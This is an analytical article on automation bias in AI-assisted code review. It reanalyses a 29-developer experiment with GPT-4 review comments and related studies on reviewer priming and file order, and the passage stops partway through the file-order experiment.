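# Automation bias and attention in AI-assisted code review

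## Code review, severity and automation bias

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed code change before the team merges it into the shared code. Companies and open-source projects do this routinely. Many teams now also use an AI reviewer, which is a language model, or an agent built on one, that writes review comments on a code change. The human reviewer may then open a change that already has comments. Psychologists who study pilots and plant operators have known for decades that people with an automated aid tend to search less for themselves, which they call automation bias. The question is whether programmers also search less when they have an AI reviewer, and what they miss if they do.

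### The review of a pull request

Today's code review grew out of the formal inspection that Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in 1976. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), it consisted of planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up, and took up to three percent of a project's total effort. Modern review is lighter. The author submits a pull request, a proposed code change with its description and discussion, and the reviewer sees a "diff", which shows the lines added and removed. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), reviewers begin by inspecting those lines, checking that tests cover them and reading the bug report or feature request behind them. They comment on particular lines, the author answers or revises, and eventually somebody approves the change.

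People mainly want code review to find defects, as Bacchelli and Bird confirmed when they observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft. But they found that reviews were less about defects than people expected, and that much of the benefit lay in spreading knowledge of the code and keeping team members aware of each other's work. Reviewers working without AI also miss many defects, so any human search that an AI reviewer displaces was already far from perfect. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of reviews failed to identify bugs in the commits they approved.

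Reviewers can see the AI's comments at different points in a code review. In AI-first review, the tool comments as soon as the pull request opens, and the reviewer sees its comments before reading the code. In human-first review, the reviewer records their own findings before seeing the AI's. In a looser arrangement between the two, the reviewer reads the code and requests the AI's comments or asks it questions along the way. AI-assisted review is no longer a niche practice. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites GitHub's own figure of 60 million reviews by its Copilot assistant.

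### Severity and type

Severity is how much harm an issue would do if the team merged the change. Issues range from optional improvements to faults that must block the merge. An issue's type is separate from its severity. A functional defect makes the program behave wrongly, such as a loop that skips the last customer on a list. A maintainability issue, such as a misleading variable name, makes the code harder to read or change but leaves its behaviour correct.

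Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 findings from nine reviews at one software company and 371 from 23 reviews by students. Excluding false positives, 77% of the company's findings concerned maintainability and 23% concerned function. Among the students, the maintainability share was 85%. They cite an earlier study of 130 inspection sessions that reported 60% maintainability issues, 18% functional defects and 22% false positives, which also works out to 77% maintainability without the false positives. Beller and colleagues, in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, classified over 1,400 changes that programmers made during review in two open-source projects and found that 75% concerned maintainability and 25% concerned function.

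That result is stable, but it describes only the issues reviewers reported, not all the issues in the code. At the company and in the student course, programmers had tested their code before review, so some functional defects were already gone. Maintainability issues also matter. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two functionally equal systems, in which programmers took 28% longer to add features to the messier one and 36% longer to fix its errors.

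Counting severe issues is not quite the same as counting functional defects, because maintainability problems are not always minor. Some scales do rank them lowest by design. *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2017) ranks defects in five steps: crashes, wrong results, poor error handling, violations of structured programming, and finally anything that affects only readability or ease of change. In *An Industrial Experience Report on Retro-inspection* (2022), inspectors re-examined about 2.5 million lines of code and found 527 major, 1,683 moderate and 1,082 minor defects. Their category of coding-standard violations covered style, but also exception handling and concurrency, where mistakes can bring a system down. In ordinary peer review, reviewers had labelled most of the violations in that category "optional".

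The 77:23 split matters for AI reviewers because of how developers build and score them. A tool that learns to imitate typical review comments will lean towards maintainability, since that is what typical comments are about, and a benchmark that rewards agreement with past human comments encourages the same lean. Maintainability comments are also easier to produce. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* points out that a model can often comment on naming or documentation from the diff alone, while finding functional defects requires an understanding of the whole change and of how the program behaves. However, *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) summarises a survey in which programmers rated comments on functional defects, validation and logic among the most useful, and those on documentation and visual layout lower. A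 tool trained to find defects, and able to read the whole repository and run the code, would not necessarily lean towards minor issues.

### Omission and commission

The term automation bias comes from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in simulated flights with computerised cockpits, and used the term for errors that arise when automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, and a commission error is accepting or acting on incorrect information because it came from the aid. In code review, a reviewer makes an omission error by overlooking a security hole they would have found alone, because the AI left no comment on that line. A reviewer makes a commission error by asking the author to "fix" correct code because the AI flagged it.

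Omission errors are harder to attribute to an aid than commission errors because they leave nothing to check. Showing that the aid caused one requires knowing what the same person, or a similar one, would have found without help. *Automation*, Skitka's 1998 report for NASA, describes an experiment designed to make this comparison. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to 100 events. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions, but it failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka reports success rates of 65% and 97%, though the averages imply about 59% for the aided group.

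The aid also gave six wrong directives, which the gauges contradicted. Participants knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not, but they still followed an average of 3.92 of the six. The aided group still did better overall, with about 89% of responses correct compared with 84% for the unaided group, because the aid was right most of the time. So an aid can improve overall accuracy while making people much worse at catching what it misses.

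The pattern also appears outside aviation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs with correct computer alerts, incorrect alerts or no alerts. Compared with no alerts, correct alerts reduced omission errors by 38 to 47%, depending on task complexity and interruptions, and incorrect alerts increased them by 25 to 33%.

### Why people search less

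The simplest proposed cause of automation bias is that accepting a suggestion takes less effort than checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, illustrates this with a randomised experiment on 2,784 people from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). Participants recruited online looked at ten tables from company reports, each with a claim of the form "emissions for this year are this value, according to the AI", and marked each claim correct or incorrect. Half of them, chosen at random, also had to type in the right value whenever they chose "incorrect". This extra step reduced the number of corrections and increased the number of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

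The effect was weak, as the authors acknowledge. People who had to type also changed fewer values that were already right, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%, a difference that disappeared in the fuller statistical model). The experimenters wrote the "AI" suggestions, and nobody worked without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show whether having an AI made anyone worse. Every error was in a visible suggestion, so the results apply only to commission errors. The experiment does support the claim that the effort of disagreeing affects how often people disagree, which is relevant to any review tool where accepting a comment takes a click and dismissing it takes a written reason.

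Another of its results may matter more for code. Participants caught a garbled number 82% of the time, but an error that required understanding the reporting rules only 31% of the time. Offering a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. Functional defects seem likely to resemble the errors of understanding. If they do, telling reviewers to try harder will not help them catch many more of these defects.

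Trust built by past success is a second possible explanation, but the evidence conflicts. Students in Skitka's experiment who thought the aid often gave wrong directives made fewer errors of both kinds, as expected if trust contributes to over-reliance. But participants on average rated the aid as less reliable than it was, about 81% when the truth was 94%, so people can over-rely on a tool without overrating it. Beck and colleagues tested first impressions by making the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and found no meaningful effect on how participants handled the next seven. However, participants who already had a favourable view of AI let more errors through. Three suggestions may be too few to affect trust. A programmer who has worked with the same AI reviewer for months has a much longer record to go on, which no short experiment reproduces.

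Attention is another explanation. An AI comment is attached to a particular line, so it marks a place as well as giving an opinion. The experiments in *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a thesis on visual search, support earlier findings that helpful cues draw attention to the marked spot and impair the search for unmarked targets. Radiologists had the same difficulty with computer marks on mammograms. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of automation bias and of "complacency", in which operators monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, and it makes attention central to its account of both. Code reviewers are in a similar position when they have their own code to write and a queue of pull requests waiting.

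The last proposed cause is shared responsibility. People often put less effort into a task when they work in a team than when they work alone, which psychologists call "social loafing". *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested for this effect in teams of a person and a robot. Forty-two students inspected images of circuit boards. Half believed that they were double-checking a robot, which had marked every defect correctly through three blocks of trials and then missed five in the fourth. These students found 3.3 of the five on average, against 4.2 for students working alone. Both groups uncovered nearly the whole surface of the boards and took their time over it. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students paired with the robot still searched the boards but thought less about what they saw. If so, the minutes a reviewer spends on a file, or the lines they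 scroll past, would not reveal the problem.

A second checker who sees the first one's results does not always perform worse. In the nonblinded experiment in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), the second of two human inspectors saw the first one's marks and searched for less time, but found as many targets. Pairs still outperformed individuals.

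Most of these participants were students or online workers with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Professional programmers reviewing code they will have to maintain may therefore be less prone to automation bias than the laboratory figures suggest.

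### A weak tool or a reviewer who stops searching

If reviewers with an AI's comments find no more of the serious issues than reviewers without them, there are two possible explanations. The AI may report only minor issues, so reviewers search for serious ones just as they would without it. Or the AI may report some serious issues, and reviewers rely on it and stop looking for the rest.

A little arithmetic separates them. Let *p* be the chance that a person alone finds a given serious issue, *r* the tool's recall (the share of serious issues that it finds), *c* the chance that the person accepts a correct comment, and *q* the chance that the person, with the tool at hand, finds a serious issue that it left unmarked. The chance that person and tool together catch the issue is then

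*rc* + (1 − *r*)*q*.

If the tool finds no serious issues, *r* is zero and the result is *q*, which equals *p* if the person searches as hard as before. Suppose instead that the tool finds 30% of serious issues, and that the person accepts all its correct comments and would find half of the issues alone. If the person keeps searching as hard, the pair catches 65%. If the person's success on unmarked issues drops from 50% to 29%, the pair catches 50%, and the tool seems to have contributed nothing. A better model would fix the tool's failure to find serious issues, but the drop in the person's success calls for a change in how people work with the model. A strong enough tool can hide that drop. With *r* at 90% and *q* at only 10%, the pair catches 91%, even though the person misses nearly all the issues the tool missed.

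The comparison of *p* with *q* has to use the same issues, because those that a tool misses may be harder for people too. Skitka's experiment met that condition, but totals alone do not. In an experiment published in 2024, 29 developers found more of the minor issues with AI comments but no more of the serious ones. Those totals are compatible with either explanation, so telling the two apart requires looking at where the reviewers searched and what the AI had marked.

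## The experiment with 29 developers and three kinds of review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez, Tayeb and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how developers review code when they start from comments an AI has already written. It appeared as a preprint in November 2024 and was presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in May 2025. Researchers often cite it as evidence that AI comments narrow a reviewer's search. The results are consistent with that, but they also fit a less worrying explanation, and the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the AI.

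### The programs and the three conditions

The developers reviewed six small programs: a maze generator, a number converter, a stopwatch, a tic-tac-toe game, a to-do list and a set of word utilities. Each came in a Java and a Python version. The Java number converter, for example, was 116 lines long. Tufano and colleagues deliberately added 48 flaws, called injected issues, to these programs, about four per version, so that they would know what there was to find. About three-quarters were maintainability issues, because they wanted roughly the mix that Mäntylä and Lassenius had found in real reviews.

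One of the functional defects was in the number converter. When a user asked for a hexadecimal (base 16) number, the program converted to base 8 instead, so 255 came out as 377 rather than FF. The program did not crash and the output looked like a number, so a reviewer had to notice that one argument in one function call was wrong. GPT-4 did not report this bug when it reviewed the program.

Each developer was meant to review one program in each of three conditions. In the unaided condition, they started from the code alone. In the GPT-4 condition, they started from a review written by ChatGPT Plus, which then ran GPT-4. In the complete condition, they started from a review that the researchers had written to cover every injected issue. The researchers had ChatGPT rephrase this review so that it would pass as AI output. The complete condition therefore imitates a tool that finds every injected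 issue and raises no false alarms, which no AI reviewer in 2024 could do.

Both assisted conditions were AI-first review. The developers worked in the code editor Visual Studio Code, where the supplied comments were already attached to the relevant lines of code. They could keep, reword or delete each comment, add their own, and run the program and its tests. At the end they rated their confidence in the review from 1 to 5. Over more than 50 hours in total, a plug-in logged which files they opened, edited and switched between.

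The researchers assigned 40 developers three reviews each, and 32 of them completed 96 reviews. To make the conditions comparable, the researchers selected 72 of these reviews, 24 per condition, so that each condition covered the same programs equally often. These came from 29 people, of whom 18 contributed three reviews, seven contributed two and four contributed one. So most participants, but not all, served as their own comparison.

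### What the developers reported

| | Unaided | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Injected issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
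| Confidence, 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported about four more issues than those who started from nothing. The difference was statistically significant and held after the researchers adjusted for the program, the language and the developer's experience. The final reviews were also much longer, averaging about 28 sentences against 16, which gives the programmer who wrote the code more to read. Verbosity is still a common complaint about AI reviewers, with 53% reporting overly verbose or complex comments in the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026).

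Most of the increase came from comments that developers left in place. Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% of the AI's issues on average, whereas 7.1 out of 8.8 is 81%. Both figures can be right if the 89% is an average of each review's percentage, because a short review that someone kept whole then counts as much as a long one that they trimmed. GPT-4's reviews did vary a lot in length, with no issues reported in the Python stopwatch and 14 in the Java maze generator.

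The extra issues did not include more of the injected ones. The median developer found half of the injected issues whether working without help or with GPT-4's review, even though that review already contained 42% of them on average. Developers given the complete review usually reported all of the injected issues, because they kept nearly every comment in it.

The experiment could have missed a practically important benefit or harm from GPT-4's review. The estimated odds of finding an injected issue (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it) were 1.0 times as high with GPT-4's review as without it, but the standard error in the paper implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 2.0. For an issue that unaided developers find half the time, that interval corresponds to a detection rate between 33% and 67% with GPT-4's review. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that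 the study may be underpowered.

Even this interval is probably too narrow. The model treats every injected issue in every review as an independent observation, but one developer who reviewed three programs could account for a dozen of them. Those results are correlated, because a careful developer will tend to find more issues than a hurried one. The program also made a large difference. The odds of finding an injected issue in the word utilities were about one-eighth of the odds in the maze generator.

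### How many issues the developers added themselves

A simple way to check whether developers searched less is to subtract the supplied comments they kept from the issues in their final reviews. Unaided developers found all 7.7 of their issues themselves. Developers given GPT-4's review added about 4.7 of their own (11.8 minus 7.1), and those given the complete review added about 5.6 (9.6 minus 4.0). By this measure, developers with GPT-4's review contributed about 40% fewer issues than unaided developers.

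The subtraction makes the loss of effort look larger than it is. A developer who would have complained about a misleading variable name has no reason to do so if the AI already has, and the issue then counts as the AI's. Developers' own contributions will therefore fall somewhat whenever they and the tool notice any of the same issues.

The complete condition allows a rough correction, because all its supplied comments were about injected issues. Each program had about four injected issues, and unaided developers found about two of them, which leaves about 5.7 other issues in the average unaided review. Developers with the complete review reported about 5.6 other issues. Automation bias would predict a drop, but the complete review does not seem to have caused developers to find fewer of the issues it had not mentioned. This is weak evidence, because the correction mixes means with medians.

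The same correction leaves a small gap of about 1.3 issues per review in the GPT-4 condition. GPT-4's average review contained about 1.7 injected issues and 7.1 others. If developers kept all the injected ones, about 5.4 of the comments they kept concerned other issues. Of the 4.7 issues they added themselves, about 0.3 would have been injected and 4.4 not, compared with 5.7 non-injected issues for unaided developers. The gap would disappear if a quarter of the 5.4 comments matched something the developer would have written anyway, which is easy to believe of remarks about naming and missing documentation.

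So the totals provide little evidence that developers searched less for minor issues. Any stronger evidence would have to come from the injected issues.

### Lost search or overlap

Suppose that whether GPT-4 finds an issue has no bearing on whether the developer does. The developer misses 50% of the injected issues and GPT-4 misses 58%, so together they would miss 0.5 × 0.58, or 29%, and find 71%. Developers with GPT-4's review actually found 50%, so on this assumption they lost about 21 percentage points by searching less.

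If GPT-4 instead finds only issues that developers would find anyway, the 42% it finds are all among the 50% they find. The two together then find 50%, even if the developer searches as hard as before. The result is also consistent with no automation bias.

The previous section's formula, *rc* + (1 − *r*)*q*, shows why the total cannot distinguish these cases. GPT-4's recall, *r*, is 0.42. Developers in the complete condition kept nearly all the correct comments, which suggests that *c*, the chance that a developer accepts a correct comment, is close to 1. If the total is 0.5, then *q*, the share of the injected issues missed by GPT-4 that developers with its review found themselves, is only about 14%.

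Tufano and colleagues interpret this as bias, arguing that developers barely looked for more issues after seeing the AI's comments. But 14% is low only if unaided developers do better on those same issues. If unaided developers and GPT-4 found issues independently, unaided developers would find 50% of the issues that GPT-4 missed, and the fall to 14% would be large. If unaided developers found every issue that GPT-4 found, they too would find only 14% of the ones it missed, and those issues would simply be harder to find. The researchers could settle this by counting how often unaided developers found the injected issues that GPT-4 missed, but the paper does not report that count.

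Other cases fall in between. The table below is based on the assumptions that unaided developers find 50% of injected issues overall and that GPT-4's review does not change how hard they search.

| Unaided developers find, of the issues GPT-4 missed | Unaided developers find, of the issues GPT-4 reported | Expected total with GPT-4's review | Expected odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | nearly 100% | 50% | 1.0 |
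| 30% | 78% | 59% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 2.4 |

The last row, the independent case, has an odds ratio above the upper end of the interval. This is evidence against the idea that developers kept searching as before and GPT-4's findings were added to theirs, but only moderate evidence, because the interval is probably too narrow. The middle row's odds ratio is well inside the interval. In that case, developers lose nothing and GPT-4's review helps a little, but a sample of this size would often fail to show the benefit.

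Complete overlap is an extreme assumption, because unaided developers would have to find almost every injected issue that GPT-4 found. If the observed 50% is accurate, it therefore suggests that aided developers searched at least somewhat less on their own. However, the figure is uncertain enough that partial overlap and bad luck could also produce it.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) provides some outside evidence on how much human reviewers and GPT-4 overlap. The researchers took 179 pull requests from open-source Java and Python projects and collected 447 comments in which human reviewers had asked for an improvement. They then asked ChatGPT-4 Turbo to review the same files. It recommended the same improvement in 45 cases (10%). The total rises to 103 (23%) when partial matches are included, where it raised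 the same type of issue in the same place but was vague or proposed a different fix.

The comments that ChatGPT made and people did not are more informative about overlap. Of its 1,290 comments, 1,189 matched no human comment. Crupi and colleagues examined 292 of these and felt able to judge 269, of which they considered 115 (43%) meaningful. One identified a bug that the human reviewers had missed, in code meant to shorten two over-long lists of domain names. The code stored the shortened second list under the first list's name, so it overwrote the first list and left the second at full length. If human reviewers miss much of what GPT-4 gets right, then complete overlap looks unlikely, and lost search becomes a better explanation of the 50%.

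This evidence applies only loosely to the experiment, though. Reviewers in open-source projects leave out issues they consider not worth raising, so a missing comment does not mean the reviewer missed the issue. Many of their requests also depend on knowledge of the project. ChatGPT saw one file at a time, although Crupi and colleagues found that giving it more context lowered its match rate. In a program of about a hundred lines with four planted flaws, the obvious flaws are likely to be obvious to both person and model. The overlap was therefore probably larger in the experiment than in these pull requests, but nobody has measured by how much.

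### Where the comments were

The lines that developers commented on are the strongest evidence for a change in behaviour. Unaided developers commented on 484 distinct lines between them, developers with GPT-4's review on 371, and developers with the complete review on 407. Of those 484 lines, 263 received no comment in either of the other conditions.

The number of lines that each review commented on did not differ clearly between conditions, but two developers reviewing the same program tended to comment on the same parts of it when they had AI comments and on different parts when they did not. Tufano and colleagues illustrate this with three reviews of the Java number converter from each condition. In the unaided reviews, the three developers raised eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented. In the reviews that started from GPT-4's comments, two of the developers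 raised three such issues between them, and the third raised none.

The researchers conclude that developers focused on the places the AI had marked instead of searching elsewhere. However, the experiment's design would produce some of this pattern anyway. Developers who reviewed the same program in the GPT-4 condition started from the same comments and kept most of them, so about 60% of the issues in their final reviews (7.1 of 11.8) came from the AI and were attached to the lines it had marked. Their reviews would resemble each other even if each person had then searched the whole program as thoroughly as an unaided developer.

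A better test would leave out the comments that developers kept and compare only the lines where they added their own. If their own comments clustered around the AI's, or if developers with AI comments left whole functions untouched that unaided developers criticised, that would be much stronger evidence of narrowed attention. Even then, the position of a comment is an indirect measure of attention, because people read many lines without commenting on them. The plug-in recorded which files developers opened, but in a short program that is weak evidence of which lines they read, and the researchers did not track eye movements.

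The loss of variety matters in practice, whatever caused it. Teams assign two reviewers to a change partly because they will notice different things. If both start from the same AI comments and submit largely the same review, the second reviewer adds less. This problem doesn't arise when each change has only one reviewer, as in the experiment.

### Time and confidence

Developers took an average of 56 minutes with GPT-4's review, 57 with the complete review and 42 without help. The medians were closer together, at 42, 50 and 37 minutes. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers had to drop 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. The experiment therefore gives no sign that AI comments save time, but it does not establish that they slow reviewers down.

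The likely reason AI reviews saved no time is that people have to read and check them. Developers with the complete review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, while unaided developers spent 12 minutes writing theirs, even though the complete review was short and entirely correct.

Developers who accepted the AI's comments and stopped searching should have finished early. On average, the developers in this experiment did not, and the time they spent on the code itself, apart from writing comments and running the program, did not differ significantly between conditions. This rules out the simplest form of automation bias, in which most reviewers approve the AI's list without searching further. It does not prove that they searched well, because the students whom Cymek and colleagues paired with a robot also did not rush their inspection of the circuit boards, yet they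 missed more defects.

Developers' confidence in their reviews differed little between conditions. It averaged 3.5 without help, 3.7 with GPT-4's review and 3.8 with the complete one, and the median was 4 in every condition. Developers with the complete review usually reported every injected issue, while the others reported about half, yet they were almost equally confident. More experienced developers were slightly more confident, but the statistical model showed no evidence that they detected more of the injected issues. A team will therefore learn little about what a review missed by asking its reviewers whether they are satisfied with it.

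### What counts as a serious issue

The experiment's best-known finding is that AI comments did not lead reviewers to find more high-severity issues. "High-severity" here refers to the issues injected into the code. Tufano and colleagues did not choose these issues for their severity, but afterwards asked two developers who had not taken part, with 16 and seven years of experience, to rate it. A rating of 1 meant that the team could approve the code before its author fixed the issue, and 3 meant that the issue had to block approval.

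The injected issues received the highest ratings, with a mean of 2.2, compared with 1.8 for the additional issues that unaided developers had found and 1.6 for GPT-4's additional issues. The gap between the injected issues and the rest was statistically significant and of medium size. One of GPT-4's comments that both raters considered minor praised a method's logic as sound and suggested that the method might benefit from more code comments. The raters thought the code was clear without them.

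These ratings support the ranking but not a sharp division into serious and trivial issues. The median injected issue received a 2, between optional and blocking. The additional issues that unaided developers raised were also mostly mild, with the same quartiles as GPT-4's, so the AI was not unusual in raising small points. The two raters agreed only modestly, with a weighted kappa of 0.315, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, they gave opposite ratings, a 1 and a 3, to only 5% of issues.

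A more important limit is that most of the injected issues left the program's behaviour correct. If about a quarter of the 48 were functional defects, there were about a dozen in all, or one per program version. Developers in each condition then had roughly 24 chances in total to find one. If a tool raised the number found from 12 to 16, the increase would be hard to distinguish from luck. The statistical model adjusts for the type of issue but does not test whether GPT-4's review helped more with some types than with others. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about bugs like the hexadecimal one, which many readers will think of when they hear "high-severity".

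The programs were also small and self-contained, so developers never had to understand how a change in one file affects another. Many functional defects in real pull requests come from such effects. The researchers worried that the issues might seem too easy, but they point out that developers found every injected issue in only 12 of the 48 reviews done without the complete list.

### Comments that were wrong

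The experiment was designed to measure omissions. The researchers planted flaws in the code but no false comments in the AI's reviews, so they did not count how often developers accepted a wrong comment because it came from the AI. The complete review contained only correct comments about planted flaws. GPT-4's review may well have contained wrong comments, but the outside raters judged how severe its issues were and did not systematically check whether they were real.

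This makes the high acceptance rate hard to interpret. Tufano and colleagues take it to mean that developers considered most of GPT-4's issues valid, which would be reassuring if the issues were valid. Crupi and colleagues examined ChatGPT comments on pull requests that did not match a human reviewer's comments. Of those they could judge, 25% were not meaningful and another 32% were generic, such as requests to double-check the change. If GPT-4's comments in the experiment were of similar quality, developers who kept more than 80% of them accepted too many. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because the sample excluded comments that matched a human reviewer's, which were more likely to be good.

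The way the editor presented the comments may also have raised the acceptance rate. The comments were already in the review, so developers had to act only if they wanted to remove one. Beck and colleagues found that people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took an extra step. Developers may have kept some comments more because of this default than because they judged them to be right.

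*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) later measured this kind of error more directly in a larger experiment. Its 385 participants had to accept or reject a proposed revision that was sometimes wrong, and they accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The experiment did not test whether AI comments reduce the search for other issues, so it does not replicate the experiment with 29 developers.

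### Replications and later citations

Tufano and colleagues called for replications, but none seems to have appeared by late 2026. In May 2026, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* still called for evaluations that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, and that measure whether AI support directs reviewers to important issues or encourages shallow review. Tufano and colleagues' experiment directly covered people working alone and with AI. It partly covered AI alone, by counting the injected issues GPT-4 had reported before any developer saw its review.

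The main claims did not change when the study was published at ICSE. The abstract in the conference programme calls the participants "professional developers", while the preprint's abstract calls them "experts". "Professional developers" is more accurate, because the categories in the statistical model include developers who had never taken part in code review. The conference abstract also says that the effect on knowledge transfer between developers remains an open question.

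Later descriptions of the experiment vary in how much they claim. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests newer AI reviewers that can explore a whole repository, accurately reports that the AI's reviews redirected attention and increased the number of low-severity issues without increasing detection of high-severity ones. Crupi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the experiment, go further. They call starting from an AI review "counterproductive" because it pushes reviewers to look only where the AI has commented and to overlook issues elsewhere. The measurements do not support "only", because developers given GPT-4's review still added nearly five issues of their own on average and found as many injected issues as unaided developers did. The experiment also did not find that AI reviews harmed detection, although the interval around its estimate does not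 rule this out.

The researchers' main advice is to show the AI's comments after the person has finished their own review, which makes sense under either explanation. If the overlap was complete, showing the comments later does not reduce detection. If developers were searching less because they already had the comments, showing them later prevents that.

How far the result applies to teams today is also limited, because the participants had never used automated review tools and so had not learned which comments to trust. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* describe habits that such new users could not have had, such as telling the AI reviewer which concerns to look for and feeding human comments back into its instructions. This kind of practice could reduce over-reliance by teaching people where the tool is weak, or increase it if a long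 run of correct comments builds trust.

A replication could separate lost search from overlap without being very large if it compared only the issues that the AI missed. In the middle case in the table above, unaided developers find 30% of those issues. Suppose that seeing the AI's comments lowers this to 14%. With four injected issues per program, the experiment would need a little over 40 reviews per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that loss. It would need about 110 if it instead compared the total number of injected issues found with the number that the developer and the AI should find together. Both figures assume that every issue is an independent observation, so a real study would need more.

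## Experiments on earlier comments, file order and AI labels

When developers start from an AI's review, its comments mark particular lines, bring certain kinds of issue to mind, supply a first draft of the developer's own review, and come from a machine. The experiment with 29 developers could not separate these influences. Four other experiments changed fewer things at a time, though none of them gave participants an AI review. One varied a single comment from a human reviewer, one varied the order of the files, and two varied the information about who or what had written the code.

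### One comment from an earlier reviewer

On most platforms, reviewers can see each other's comments as soon as they are written. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether seeing an earlier comment distorts the next reviewer's search. Psychologists call it priming when something a person has just seen affects what they notice or think of next. The researchers expected a comment about one type of bug to help reviewers find more bugs of that type but distract them from other types.

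Eighty-five developers took part online, and 73% of them had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed one of two short Java changes, each with three bugs, two of one type and one of another. The researchers asked everyone to find as many bugs as possible and to ignore maintainability issues. About half, chosen at random, also saw a comment that seemed to come from an earlier reviewer and pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers recorded whether each developer found the other matching bug and whether they found the bug of the different type.

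In the first change, the comment was about a null parameter. In Java, "null" stands for the absence of an object, and a method that receives null when it needs an object will usually crash. Reviewers rarely check for this because they assume the calling code has already done so. In the second change, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input for which the program returned the wrong value. Reviewers normally look for corner cases.

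| Comment shown | Bug still to be found | Found with the comment | Found without it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null parameter | Another null parameter | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | 12.2 (2.2 to 67.9) |
| Null parameter | Corner case | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 0.43 (0.09 to 2.0) |
| Corner case | Another corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 1.8 (0.5 to 5.8) |
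| Corner case | Null value, not a parameter | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 0.81 (0.25 to 2.6) |

The comment about a null parameter made developers about five times as likely to find the other null-parameter bug. The table gives 12 because it reports an odds ratio. The interval is very wide because only two developers found this bug without the comment, but even its lower end shows a sizeable effect. The comment gave no hint of where the other bug was, so it must have changed what developers were looking for. Those who missed the bug without the comment often said they had focused on the program's logic or did not usually check for null.

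The comment about a corner case had no clear effect. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise forget to look for, and so help little with bugs they already have in mind. That fits the results, although the interval for corner cases is wide enough to include a useful benefit.

The evidence that comments do no harm is weaker. In both changes, developers who saw the comment found the bug of the other type somewhat less often, though neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers argue that the effect would be trivial even if a much larger sample showed the same detection rates. But the first change's drop from 82% to 67% would matter to a team that relies on review to catch bugs. Across both changes, 27 of 43 developers (63%) found the other type of bug with the comment and 30 of 42 (71%) found it without. Combining the two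 odds ratios gives about 0.64, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.25 to 1.6. If reviewers find 71% of such bugs without a comment, that interval corresponds to finding between about 39% and 80% with one. The experiment therefore did not show that comments narrow reviewers' search, but it cannot rule out a moderate narrowing.

Developers might be unusually hard to prime, which would explain why the study found no harm. To check this, the researchers gave participants a standard psychological test. They briefly showed them words containing the letter T, then asked whether more English words contain T or some other letter. About 70% leaned towards T, as expected of people who can be primed.

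### The order of the files

GitHub and Gerrit, two widely used review platforms, list the changed files in alphabetical order. This order isn't based on any judgement of the code, so reviewers have no reason to trust or distrust it. If it affects which bugs they find, reviewers can miss bugs without relying on anyone else's judgement.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) began by analyzing 219,476 pull requests from 138 open-source Java projects. Files listed earlier received more comments, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file contained tests. However, files early in the alphabet could differ from later ones in ways these adjustments miss, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

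In the experiment, 106 people, 72 of them software developers, reviewed a change made up of five files of similar length. The first and last files each contained one bug, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants. This let them compare how often people found the same bug when its file came first and when it came last.

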